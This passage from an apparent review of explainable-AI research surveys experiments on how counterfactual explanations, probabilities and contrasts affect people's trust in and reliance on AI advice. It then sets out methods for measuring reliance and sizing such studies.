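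Input contrasts and action contrasts may well affect people differently. An input contrast such as "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant had lived one street away" gives a reader something to object to. An action contrast such as "70% survive with surgery, 55% without it" offers a second option but contains little that would expose a mistake in the figures. Input contrasts might therefore make people suspicious of bad advice when action contrasts would not, though this is a guess that nobody has tested.

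### Counterfactuals and probabilities side by side

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about what those people liked, had done or would do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was right on 9 of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

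One group saw a table with the agent's probability for each answer. Another read a sentence that named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change to make it the most likely. The experiment compared confidence scores with input contrasts, so the evidence is indirect on both sides of the comparison. Participants rated 30 statements about how well they understood and could use the explanations, and completed a separate trust questionnaire. The table here shows five of the eight groups.

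| Shown with the suggested answer | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Three similar cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Experts' votes, in a sentence | 166 | 60.5 |
| Nothing | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probabilities | 145 | 61.3 |

Counterfactuals received the highest explainability ratings of all eight groups and probabilities the lowest, a difference of almost one standard deviation (*p* < .001). Counterfactuals were also the only format that people rated significantly higher than no explanation.

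Some of this gap probably comes from the questionnaire, because several statements are about whether the user could follow or repeat the steps that led to the agent's answer, and a table of percentages contains no steps. The layout may also have mattered, since a sentence giving the percentage of experts who had chosen an answer scored significantly higher than the table (*p* = .025), although it gave much the same kind of information. Unlike a bare probability, the sentence also specified what the percentage was a share of.

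Despite the ratings, the groups did not differ significantly in trust, accuracy or speed, or in how often they accepted the agent's right and wrong suggestions. But with only about 36 people per group, the experiment would miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation more often than not. Trust was higher by roughly that much (3.4 points) with counterfactuals than with probabilities.

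*User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller group but had every participant try every format, which gave more data per person. Twenty university students each made 36 decisions about medicine doses for chronic illnesses. They read a patient's test results and recent activities, saw the dose that a simulated AI recommended, and decided whether to follow it. The recommendation came with a plain-language explanation, a counterfactual, a similar case or a probability. A medical expert agreed with the AI in a third of the decisions, disagreed in another third, and gave no opinion in the rest. Sensors recorded the students' heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

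| Explanation | Trust | Followed the advice | Decision time | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 5.03 | 73% | 6.8 s | 4.4 |
| Counterfactual | 5.60 | 84% | 9.5 s | 4.4 |
| Similar case | 5.52 | 79% | 7.6 s | 4.5 |
| Probability | 5.20 | 78% | 7.1 s | 5.3 |

Students trusted the AI significantly more with counterfactuals than with plain-language explanations, but not significantly more than with probabilities. The differences in how often they followed the advice narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06). Tao and colleagues suggest that the counterfactuals worked partly as warnings, because they described unwelcome results, such as needing more medicine after neglecting one's own care. These counterfactuals again contrasted inputs, and the probabilities were presumably confidence scores, so the study is only indirect evidence about counterfactual outcome probabilities.

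Skin conductance was significantly lower with counterfactuals than with probabilities. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that people who trust a system are more relaxed. But conductance was just as low with plain-language explanations, which the students trusted least, so it does not seem to have varied with trust. People may find numbers about their medicine more stressful than sentences.

The expert's opinion mattered far more than the format. Students followed the AI 96% of the time when the expert agreed with it, 76% when there was no expert and 64% when the expert disagreed. The format made a significant difference only when there was no expert opinion. Tao and colleagues don't report how often the recommended doses were correct, so we can't tell whether students were right to follow 84% of them.

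Tao and colleagues cite Silva and colleagues as also finding that counterfactuals increase trust, but Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between any two formats.

### Wrong advice about stroke patients

The best-known evidence that counterfactuals reduce overreliance comes from a very small study, Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists, with almost 13 years of experience on average, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk.

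Each participant used two versions of the system. The first showed the AI's assessment with a chart of salient features, the three measurements that had most influenced the assessment. The second added written counterfactuals, such as how much smaller two joint angles would have to be for the AI to score the range of motion as limited instead of full. These counterfactuals describe changes to the AI's inputs, not outcome probabilities, so the evidence is indirect. Participants judged each video before they saw the AI's assessment. The researchers chose the eight cases in each version so that the AI was right on only three.

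Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which rewards people both for finding the cases of a given type and for not applying that label to other cases. After wrong advice, everyone did worse than on their own, but less so with counterfactuals:

| | Salient features | Features and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists' F1 score after wrong advice | down 8.6 points | down 2.8 points |
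| Laypeople's F1 score after wrong advice | down 18.0 points | down 14.0 points |
| Average time per decision | 57 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Trust in the system (0–100) | 73.8 | 45.2 |

Decisions took 18 seconds longer with counterfactuals, and participants found that version more frustrating, less useful and harder work. Eight participants preferred each version, and one was undecided.

Lee and Chew argue that the lower trust was better calibrated, since the AI was right in only 37.5% of the cases. This holds for the cases in the experiment, but the same model had F1 scores of 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation in tests on all the patients. A trust score of 74 would therefore suit the system in ordinary use better than 45.

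The researchers also counted how often people followed the AI. With counterfactuals, participants rejected more wrong advice, but they rejected more right advice as well:

| | Extra rejections of wrong advice | Extra rejections of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 out of 35 (31 points) | 6 out of 21 (29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 out of 50 (56 points) | 4 out of 30 (13 points) |

The published percentages are lower because Lee and Chew divide by all decisions, both right and wrong. Divided this way, the counts suggest that counterfactuals made therapists more sceptical of all advice but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Laypeople did get better at this.

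However, the counts for laypeople are hard to reconcile with their F1 scores. If they rejected wrong advice in 28 more cases out of 50 with counterfactuals, their final judgements should have been far better, but their F1 score fell only 4 points less after the advice. Perhaps they were already judging those cases better before they saw any advice, which could happen if the two versions used different videos. The F1 drops are more reliable evidence because they compare each person's judgements of the same cases before and after the advice.

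### Adding counterfactuals to a risk score

One experiment did show people the chance of a real outcome. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each participant judged 30 defendants from real court records. The AI's risk score estimated this likelihood on the same scale, so it worked as a standalone outcome probability.

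Some participants also saw three input contrasts per defendant. For a high-risk defendant, these were altered profiles, perhaps with a higher age or fewer previous convictions, that the AI would have rated as low risk. The study therefore tests the effect of adding input contrasts to an outcome probability, but not the effect of showing the risk under a second action, such as release with supervision.

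Ibrahim and colleagues scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error. A person who gives a 70% chance of a new crime scores 0.91 if it happens and 0.51 if it does not. The AI averaged 0.80, and people without its help averaged about 0.71 (calculated from the published results). The table shows how much of that gap each display closed.

| Shown | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 56% |
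| Score and all factors, ranked by importance | 54% |
| Score and the strongest factor in each direction | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any fact | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change only three facts | 38% |

The score helped, but none of the explanations improved on it significantly. However, when the score was badly wrong, rating a defendant who did not reoffend as high risk or one who did as low risk, people who saw the counterfactuals that could change any fact made significantly better estimates than people who saw the score alone (*p* < .05). They were also the only group whose opinions of the AI's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced.

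Both findings come from a study with dozens of statistical comparisons, so a few results at this significance level would turn up by chance. If the first finding is real, people did better when the score was wrong but no better overall, so they probably did slightly worse when it was right.

In their comments, one participant described lowering the risk estimate whenever a defendant was close to the age at which the AI would have given a lower score. This is a sensible way to smooth out an abrupt cut-off if the cut-off exists only in the model. Others said they ignored the counterfactuals because they described defendants with extreme ages or unrelated crimes. One complained that the counterfactuals showed users "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why".

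Counterfactuals also gave users' own beliefs about the AI more influence. In every group, people adjusted the scores of black defendants downwards more than those of white defendants, and some wrote that they expected the algorithm to be racially biased. The gap between these adjustments was 0.15 points with the score alone and 0.59 points with the counterfactuals that could change any fact. Participants in that last group could not tell how fair the score was, so their larger adjustment was not a response to evidence.

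Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, also showed counterfactuals and percentages on one screen. This evidence is again indirect, because the percentages were a confidence score and the model's accuracy rather than counterfactual outcome probabilities. In their study, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with no AI, with the AI's prediction and the two percentages, or with those plus one of four kinds of explanation. The counterfactual explanation showed three altered applications that would have changed the AI's prediction.

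Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall. When the AI was right, people who saw them followed it more and found the task less demanding, even though they rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than other explanations. In Lee and Chew's study, by contrast, counterfactuals made people slower and more inclined to reject good advice.

The confidence score had a strong effect of its own. People relied more on the AI when its confidence was high, and they found those decisions easier. The extra reliance was a mistake in this experiment, because the AI was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had chosen the cases to balance several conditions, and participants could not have known this. The scores ranged from 9% to 85%. Like the scores in Le and colleagues' study, they were not the probability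 that the prediction was right, so users who read "9%" that way would have wrongly concluded that the opposite decision was 91% likely to be correct.

### Rents and house prices

In two experiments on property prices, counterfactuals increased reliance only under certain conditions. Both experiments used input contrasts and amounts of money rather than outcome probabilities, so they are indirect evidence.

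*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) describes an experiment in which 380 people imagined subletting six apartments. They set a rent, saw an AI's recommendation, and then set a final rent. A higher rent would bring more profit but make it harder to find a tenant. Participants saw no explanation, the features that mattered most, or those features with a counterfactual.

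The "AI" was a simple program that added or subtracted a random 10–20% from whatever rent the person had proposed. People nevertheless moved most of the way towards its recommendation:

| Average movement towards the advice | No explanation | Important features | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to raise the rent | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Advice to lower the rent | 69% | 73% | 78% |

Counterfactuals had no significant effect on reliance overall, but they increased it when the AI advised lowering the rent (*p* = .02). If someone proposed $1,000 and the AI recommended $830, the average person would settle on about $883 without an explanation and $867 with a counterfactual. The researchers suggest that people feared losing a tenant more than they valued extra profit, so no explanation could persuade them to charge more. But they split the results this way after noticing the pattern, so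 both the effect and the reason for it need to be tested with new data.

The questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust between the groups, although the lowered rents suggested that the explanations influenced participants' decisions. The experiment could not test whether the explanations helped, because the recommendations were random and the apartments had no correct rent. If anything, an explanation that makes random advice more persuasive is dangerous.

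Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, used a real model and houses with known prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual might be that the model would value a house €50,000 lower if its living area were 92 square metres. An interval counterfactual would give a range of areas instead, such as 88 to 96 square metres (these areas are made up). This range covers the feature values that would change the prediction, not the margin of error around the price, so it differs from the uncertainty ranges that gig drivers and nurses saw.

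The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, estimated the true price and then learned it.
2. For another 20, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. In half of these cases, the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

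In the first stage, people with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than people without explanations, while the improvement with point counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (*p* = .079). In the second stage, none of the explanations helped people estimate the price or predict what the AI would do. In the third stage, people who had seen interval counterfactuals handed the decision to the AI significantly more often than people without explanations, but people who had seen point counterfactuals did not.

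The effect disappeared when some facts were hidden. All groups then chose the AI at similar rates, more than half of the time. When people lack information, they may not need an explanation to see that delegating a decision makes sense.

Röber and colleagues provide only weak evidence that a range works better than a single value, though they say their results clearly show the superiority of interval explanations. Only the interval group differed significantly from the group without explanations, but in the first stage the three explanation groups did not differ significantly from each other.

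Relying more on the AI probably helped people in this experiment, because their own estimates tended to be further from the true price than the AI's. But the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so we don't know whether the same people would have kept delegating to a less accurate model.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in ways that could produce most of the disagreement between them.

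| Task | How often the AI was right | Main comparison | Result with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about people | 9 of 14 | Other formats and no explanation | No clear change in trust or reliance |
| Medicine doses | Not reported | Other formats | More trust than with plain language |
| Stroke exercises | 3 of 8 | Salient features | Less trust and less reliance |
| Pretrial risk | Varied | Risk score alone | Better estimates only where the score misled |
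| Loans | 5 of 8 | Other AI displays and no AI | More reliance when the AI was right |
| Rents | No right answer | No explanation | More reliance on advice to charge less |
| House prices | Usually closer than people | No explanation | More reliance with intervals |

Whether an explanation looks helpful can depend on how often the advice is right. An explanation that makes people doubt all advice will improve their results if most of it is wrong and harm them if most of it is right. Suppose the AI were right in 90 out of 100 cases and counterfactuals raised rejection rates by as much as they did in Lee and Chew's study. Taking the study's counts at face value, therapists would reject about 3 more wrong recommendations, but also about 26 more correct ones. Laypeople would reject about 6 more wrong recommendations and 12 more correct ones.

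On the same assumptions, counterfactuals would help therapists only if the AI were right less than 52% of the time, and laypeople only if it were right less than 81% of the time. Few hospitals would use a system that poor. People would probably become less sceptical of a better system as they got to know it, so the real harm might be smaller, but a study in which most of the advice was wrong can't show whether this would happen. More reliance helps only when the AI is right. Cau and Spano's result is encouraging because they looked at those cases separately.

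The comparison group also matters. Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals with salient features, which earlier research had linked to overreliance, and no group saw the AI's assessment without an explanation. The counterfactuals may only have undone harm caused by the chart beside them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing counterfactuals with an unexplained score, and found no overall benefit. The equivalent test for an outcome-probability explanation would compare an action contrast with a plain recommendation and with the probability for the recommended action alone.

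Some of the effect may come from the extra time and effort counterfactuals require rather than from their content. Counterfactuals slowed down both the therapists and the students who judged medicine doses, which gave them more time to notice mistakes. In the house-price experiment, the groups took about equally long, and counterfactuals increased reliance. An action contrast such as "73.6% against 0%" is quick to read, so it is unlikely to slow people down.

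Wrong advice hurt therapists' decisions less than laypeople's with either version of the system, presumably because therapists could see when a patient was leaning to one side. They could also judge whether the changes in a counterfactual made clinical sense. But this evidence comes from one study with only seven therapists, so it is unclear whether counterfactuals help experts more or less than other people. Cau and Spano tested a different trait, the enjoyment of hard thinking, and found that it made no significant difference to accuracy or to how demanding people found the task.

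Researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Röber and colleagues call the choice to let the AI decide "demonstrated trust", while in the rent experiment similar behaviour is called reliance and "trust" refers only to questionnaire answers. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, people who found the agent's explanations better also reported trusting it more (a correlation of 0.56), but they were no more likely to accept its suggestions. A claim that counterfactuals "increase trust" could therefore mean that people feel more trust in the AI, rely on it more, or both.

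### Using contrast to prompt doubt

If a contrast makes people more sceptical, a designer could show it only when more scepticism is needed. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant did 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

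Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers responded with two kinds of text, both written by a language model. If trust was above 8, the AI's answer came with a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. If trust was below 5, the answer came with a supporting explanation. A counter-explanation compares the AI's answer with other possible answers. It is neither an input contrast nor an action contrast, so this evidence is also indirect.

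| | Counter-explanation when trust was high | Supporting explanation when trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Error it targets | Overreliance, down 10–23% | Underreliance, down 13–31% |
| Both errors combined | Down 19–36% | Down 9–38% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Up 8–20% | Up 10–19% |

The ranges cover doctors with a well-calibrated AI and laypeople with either a well-calibrated or an overconfident one. They apply only to problems where the person's trust was at the relevant level and their first answer differed from the AI's, so the benefit over a whole session was smaller. Using both kinds of text in the same session worked better than using either alone.

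Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them with every answer. When the AI was overconfident and trust was high, people who always saw one did worse than people who never did. Users probably stop reading a warning that appears every time. This is a reason to be cautious about attaching the same contrast to every piece of advice, as most of the other experiments did.

In another experiment, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. This delay also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, without any explanation. Showing people with low trust the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds had no such benefit. Srinivasan and Thomason did not compare the delay directly with counter-explanations, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from the time it takes to read them.

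A practical weakness of the method is that the system has to know how much the user trusts it. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, which few doctors would accept on a ward. The researchers tried to infer trust from users' behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough.

A counter-explanation for an outcome probability could state the main reason to doubt the figure, as in "70% of patients like this survive with surgery, but few of those patients were over 80." A system could show the caveat only to users who have accepted its last ten recommendations unchanged, though that would be a crude substitute for asking users how much they trust it.

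Miller, who objected to probabilities in explanations, has proposed a more thorough change that he calls evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support. The user picks hypotheses to consider, such as possible diagnoses, and the system lists the evidence for and against each one without recommending any.

One way to measure the evidence is to compare how common a finding is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart problem (the figures are invented):

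| Finding | Patients with a heart problem | Other patients | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain during exercise | 60% | 20% | × 3 |
| Relief from antacids | 10% | 40% | × ¼ |

If the findings are independent within each group, together they multiply the odds by ¾, which lowers a 20% chance of a heart problem to about 16%. A confidence score would show only the 16%. The table shows that one finding is strong evidence for a heart problem and another is strong evidence against it, so the doctor can check whether the patient's report of relief from antacids is reliable.

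Le, Miller and others tested a design of this kind in 2024. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but they showed slightly more underreliance. The design deals with evidence for a prediction rather than the results of an action, so this study too is indirect evidence about outcome probabilities.

An action contrast can also leave out the recommendation, giving the chance of survival with and without treatment and letting the doctor choose. But figures of 70% with treatment and 55% without still amount to a recommendation for anyone who cares only about survival. A designer could bring the display closer to Miller's proposal by listing the evidence behind each figure, such as how many similar patients it came from and how they differed from the current patient. A doctor who saw that the 55% came from 12 patients,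 most of them too frail for surgery, would have reason to question the comparison.

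## Testing the explanation on users

To separate what a probability does to users from what naming an alternative does, a test needs four versions of the same advice. Here they are for someone choosing a road in a driving simulator (the figures are invented):

| | Alternative not named | Alternative named |
|---|---|---|
| **No probability** | "Take the valley road." | "Take the valley road rather than the mountain road." |
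| **Probability** | "Take the valley road: 70% chance of arriving on time." | "Take the valley road: 70% chance of arriving on time, against 55% by the mountain road." |

Comparing the plain recommendation with the 70% version isolates the effect of a single number, and comparing the plain recommendation with the version that names both roads without figures isolates the effect of mentioning an alternative. Going from one probability to two adds both a mention of another road and its odds. Researchers can separate these by subtracting the effect of mentioning the road without figures. If naming the mountain road reduces overreliance by 2 percentage points without probabilities and by 10 points with them, the remaining 8 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction.

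The situations must be the same in all four conditions, unlike in the robot survey. Each participant should see only one version, because someone who has seen a contrast may wonder about the missing figure in versions that leave it out. Offering at least three roads also helps, because with only two, people can infer the alternative from "take the valley road".

A simulator lets the researchers find out which road really has the best chance, so they can score advice as right or wrong whatever happens on a single trip. Some of the advice and the probabilities displayed with it have to be wrong. Ideally the system makes these mistakes by itself, because if researchers scatter a simulated AI's errors at random, participants have no pattern to detect. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. Participants also need some knowledge that the system lacks,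 such as a traffic report, or they have no reason to overrule it.

The methods in this section come from experiments on other kinds of AI advice, so the evidence for them is indirect.

### Measuring reliance

Two measures need only the final decision:

- Agreement = right advice followed ÷ all right advice
- Recovery = correct choices after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice

When there are only two options, overreliance is 100% minus recovery.

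In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether sellers' prices for used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Each participant judged 16 cases from the same pool of 64. In a two-by-two design, some people saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, some saw written explanations, some saw both and some saw neither.

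| | Plain advice | Assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Recovery | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 points, but people had not become better at spotting errors. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right half the time, accuracy would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4% at the same rates of agreement and recovery.

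*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for how often users will be right if they cannot tell good advice from bad. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a user who accepts half of its advice at random will be right 50% of the time, and one who accepts 90% at random will be right 66% of the time.

Agreement also counts people who would have made the same choice without the AI. To leave them out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, compare decisions made before and after the advice, and count only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

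- Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used both measures in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They showed each of 223 dermatologists 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw an AI's rating and could then change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures.

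| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

Relative AI reliance was 10.0% (139 of 1,384), and relative self-reliance was 85.6% (487 of 569). Agreement and recovery, the simpler measures, were very different, at 70% and 44%. In 95% of the cases of agreement, the dermatologists had been right before they saw the advice. Recovery was low mostly because they had often been wrong from the start, not because the AI misled them.

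Somebody who ignored the AI completely would score 100% on relative self-reliance, so these dermatologists' 85.6% is not enough to show good judgement. They gave up their own answer in 10.0% of cases where it was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and in 14.4% of cases where it was right and the advice was wrong. These rates give no sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

The scoring may be partly to blame. Küper and colleagues counted ratings from 41 to 60 as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion therefore still counted as wrong, while one who moved from 70 to 55 went from right to wrong. A finer measure, the weight of advice, avoids the cut-offs:

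Weight of advice = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

If a user starts at 30, sees 80 from the AI and moves to 50, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. By this measure, the dermatologists did move slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The measure suits experiments in which users estimate a probability themselves.

Researchers should report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, because an explanation can improve one and damage the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

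Asking for a first decision can also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people judge which university students were likely to drop out. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed wrong predictions significantly more often than those who saw it at once (*p* = .001). Earlier research had found the opposite, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Researchers can add groups who see the advice immediately, as most users would, and check whether their agreement and recovery are similar.

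### What a perfect user could earn

A 60% success rate may be poor if the display contained enough information to reach 80%, or excellent if nobody could have done better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares participants with an ideal user who draws the best possible conclusions from the same information.

In a hypothetical example, a driver chooses between two roads and earns £1 for choosing the better one. On 100 trips, the driver's first choice differs from the AI's recommendation. The display shows the probability for each road, and the gap between the two is large on half of these trips.

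| Displayed probabilities | Trips | AI right | Driver's first choice right | Driver follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 40% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 52% against 48% | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30 |

1. **Find the best fixed strategy.** Always following the AI earns £60 and always ignoring it earns £40. The better of the two, £60, is the rational baseline.
2. **Find the best possible result.** An ideal user follows the AI when the gap is large (£45) and ignores it when the gap is small (£35). The total, £80, is the rational benchmark.
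3. **Calculate what the driver earned.** If the driver follows right and wrong advice equally often within each row, the 50 trips with a large gap earn £37 and the others £23. The total is £60.
4. **Find the best result at the driver's own level of reliance.** The driver followed the AI on 70 trips. An ideal user who also had to follow it on 70 would choose all 50 with a large gap and 20 with a small one, earning £45 + £6 + £21, or £72.

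The driver fell £20 short of the benchmark. Following the AI too often cost £8 (the reliance loss), and following it on the wrong trips cost £12 (the discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, also £20 here, which gives 40% and 60%. A warning to trust the AI less could therefore recover no more than £8. Drivers would have to consider the size of the gap to recover the rest.

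Researchers can also use the benchmark to value the explanation. If drivers can recognise the trips with a small gap only from the display, even an ideal user could earn no more than £60 without the second probability. Adding that probability is worth up to £20 per 100 disagreements, but this driver gained none of it. Researchers should therefore calculate a separate benchmark for each of the four versions of the advice.

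Measuring mistakes by the money they lose gives small mistakes little weight. If drivers instead earned £1 for arriving on time, and the displayed probabilities were accurate, choosing the worse road would cost them 40p on average when the chances of arriving on time were 80% and 40%. It would cost only 4p when the chances were 52% and 48%.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The participants had relied on it more than an ideal user would, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost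 nothing by consulting their own judgement. A small pilot study would reveal this problem before the researchers paid for the full experiment.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, because the calculation assumes that each case's answer can be known from its details. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

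### What to tell participants

People can't work out the best decision without knowing what counts as a good result. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) looked at 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

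One of their examples is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that booking earns £1 if the flight is on time and loses £3 if it is late, while not booking earns nothing. The participant should then book only if the chance of a delay is below 25%. A participant who does not know the payoffs might think that booking a late flight is only as bad as passing up an on-time one, and so book when the chance of a delay is 40%. The researchers would record this as an error of judgement, even though it came from their failure to explain the payoffs.

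Participants in the driving experiment need to know three things before they start:

- The outcome: "A trip succeeds if you arrive within 30 minutes."
- The payoff: "You earn £1 for each successful trip and nothing for the others."
- The prior, meaning how likely something is before they see the details of a case: "In 100 earlier trips, the recommended road was the best one 75 times."

The researchers should judge decisions by the same rule and, as Hullman and colleagues advise, not by how a single case turns out.

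### Why ratings and predictions are not enough

It is easier to ask people whether they like an explanation, or to have them predict the AI's next answer, than to set up a realistic decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that both shortcuts can lead researchers to choose the wrong design. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, an AI judged from photographs whether plates of food contained more than a certain share of fat. One explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Some participants predicted the AI's answer, while 65 others saw its answer and made their own decision about the food.

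| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more by people predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more by people making decisions | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences reversed when the task changed. People who made real decisions trusted the list of ingredients more, although it made them significantly worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

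Eleven people also thought aloud while making the decisions. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as did the people who had only predicted the AI's answers. Having to talk probably made them study the explanations more closely. Think-aloud sessions are good for finding confusing wording, but they may not show how people use an explanation when nobody is listening.

Asking users to predict the robot's choice is an especially weak test of an action contrast, because anyone who reads "73.6% against 0%" can tell that the robot will choose the first option, even if both figures are wrong.

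People's answers to trust questionnaires are somewhat related to their behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between reported trust and agreement with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and how often people followed the AI. Squaring these correlations shows that the questionnaires accounted for about 6% and 18% of the variation in behaviour, too little for a questionnaire to replace measuring people's decisions.

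Even asking users for a probability estimate is not a substitute for asking them for a decision. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated a defendant's chance of rearrest and also made a yes-or-no prediction. The two answers did not correspond in any consistent way.

### How many participants

Suppose that overreliance is 40% with a single probability and the researchers hope that a contrast will reduce it to 30%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent judgements they need in each group is

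*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.3, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353.

Ten judgements by one person provide less information than ten judgements by ten people, because someone who follows one piece of bad advice is more likely to follow the next. If each person makes *m* judgements and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many judgements as it would if they were all independent. For ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 671 judgements, or 68 people. At a correlation of 0.3, each group would need 131 people, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation.

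People can only over-rely on advice that is wrong, so all ten judgements have to be about wrong advice. If the AI is right 75% of the time, each person would have to judge 40 cases to reach ten. If each person judged 16 cases, as in the used-car experiment, only four would involve wrong advice, and each group would need 115 people.

Measuring relative self-reliance requires even more people, because it excludes cases where the person's first answer was wrong. The dermatologists' first answer was right in about half of the cases where the AI was wrong. At that rate, a person who receives wrong advice on ten cases provides about five usable judgements, and detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 60% to 70% would require 99 people per group.

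Detecting the interaction takes the most participants, because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. If naming the alternative lowers overreliance from 40% to 30% when the advice includes probabilities, and has no effect when it doesn't, they need about 139 people in each of the four groups, or 556 in total. This assumes ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person.

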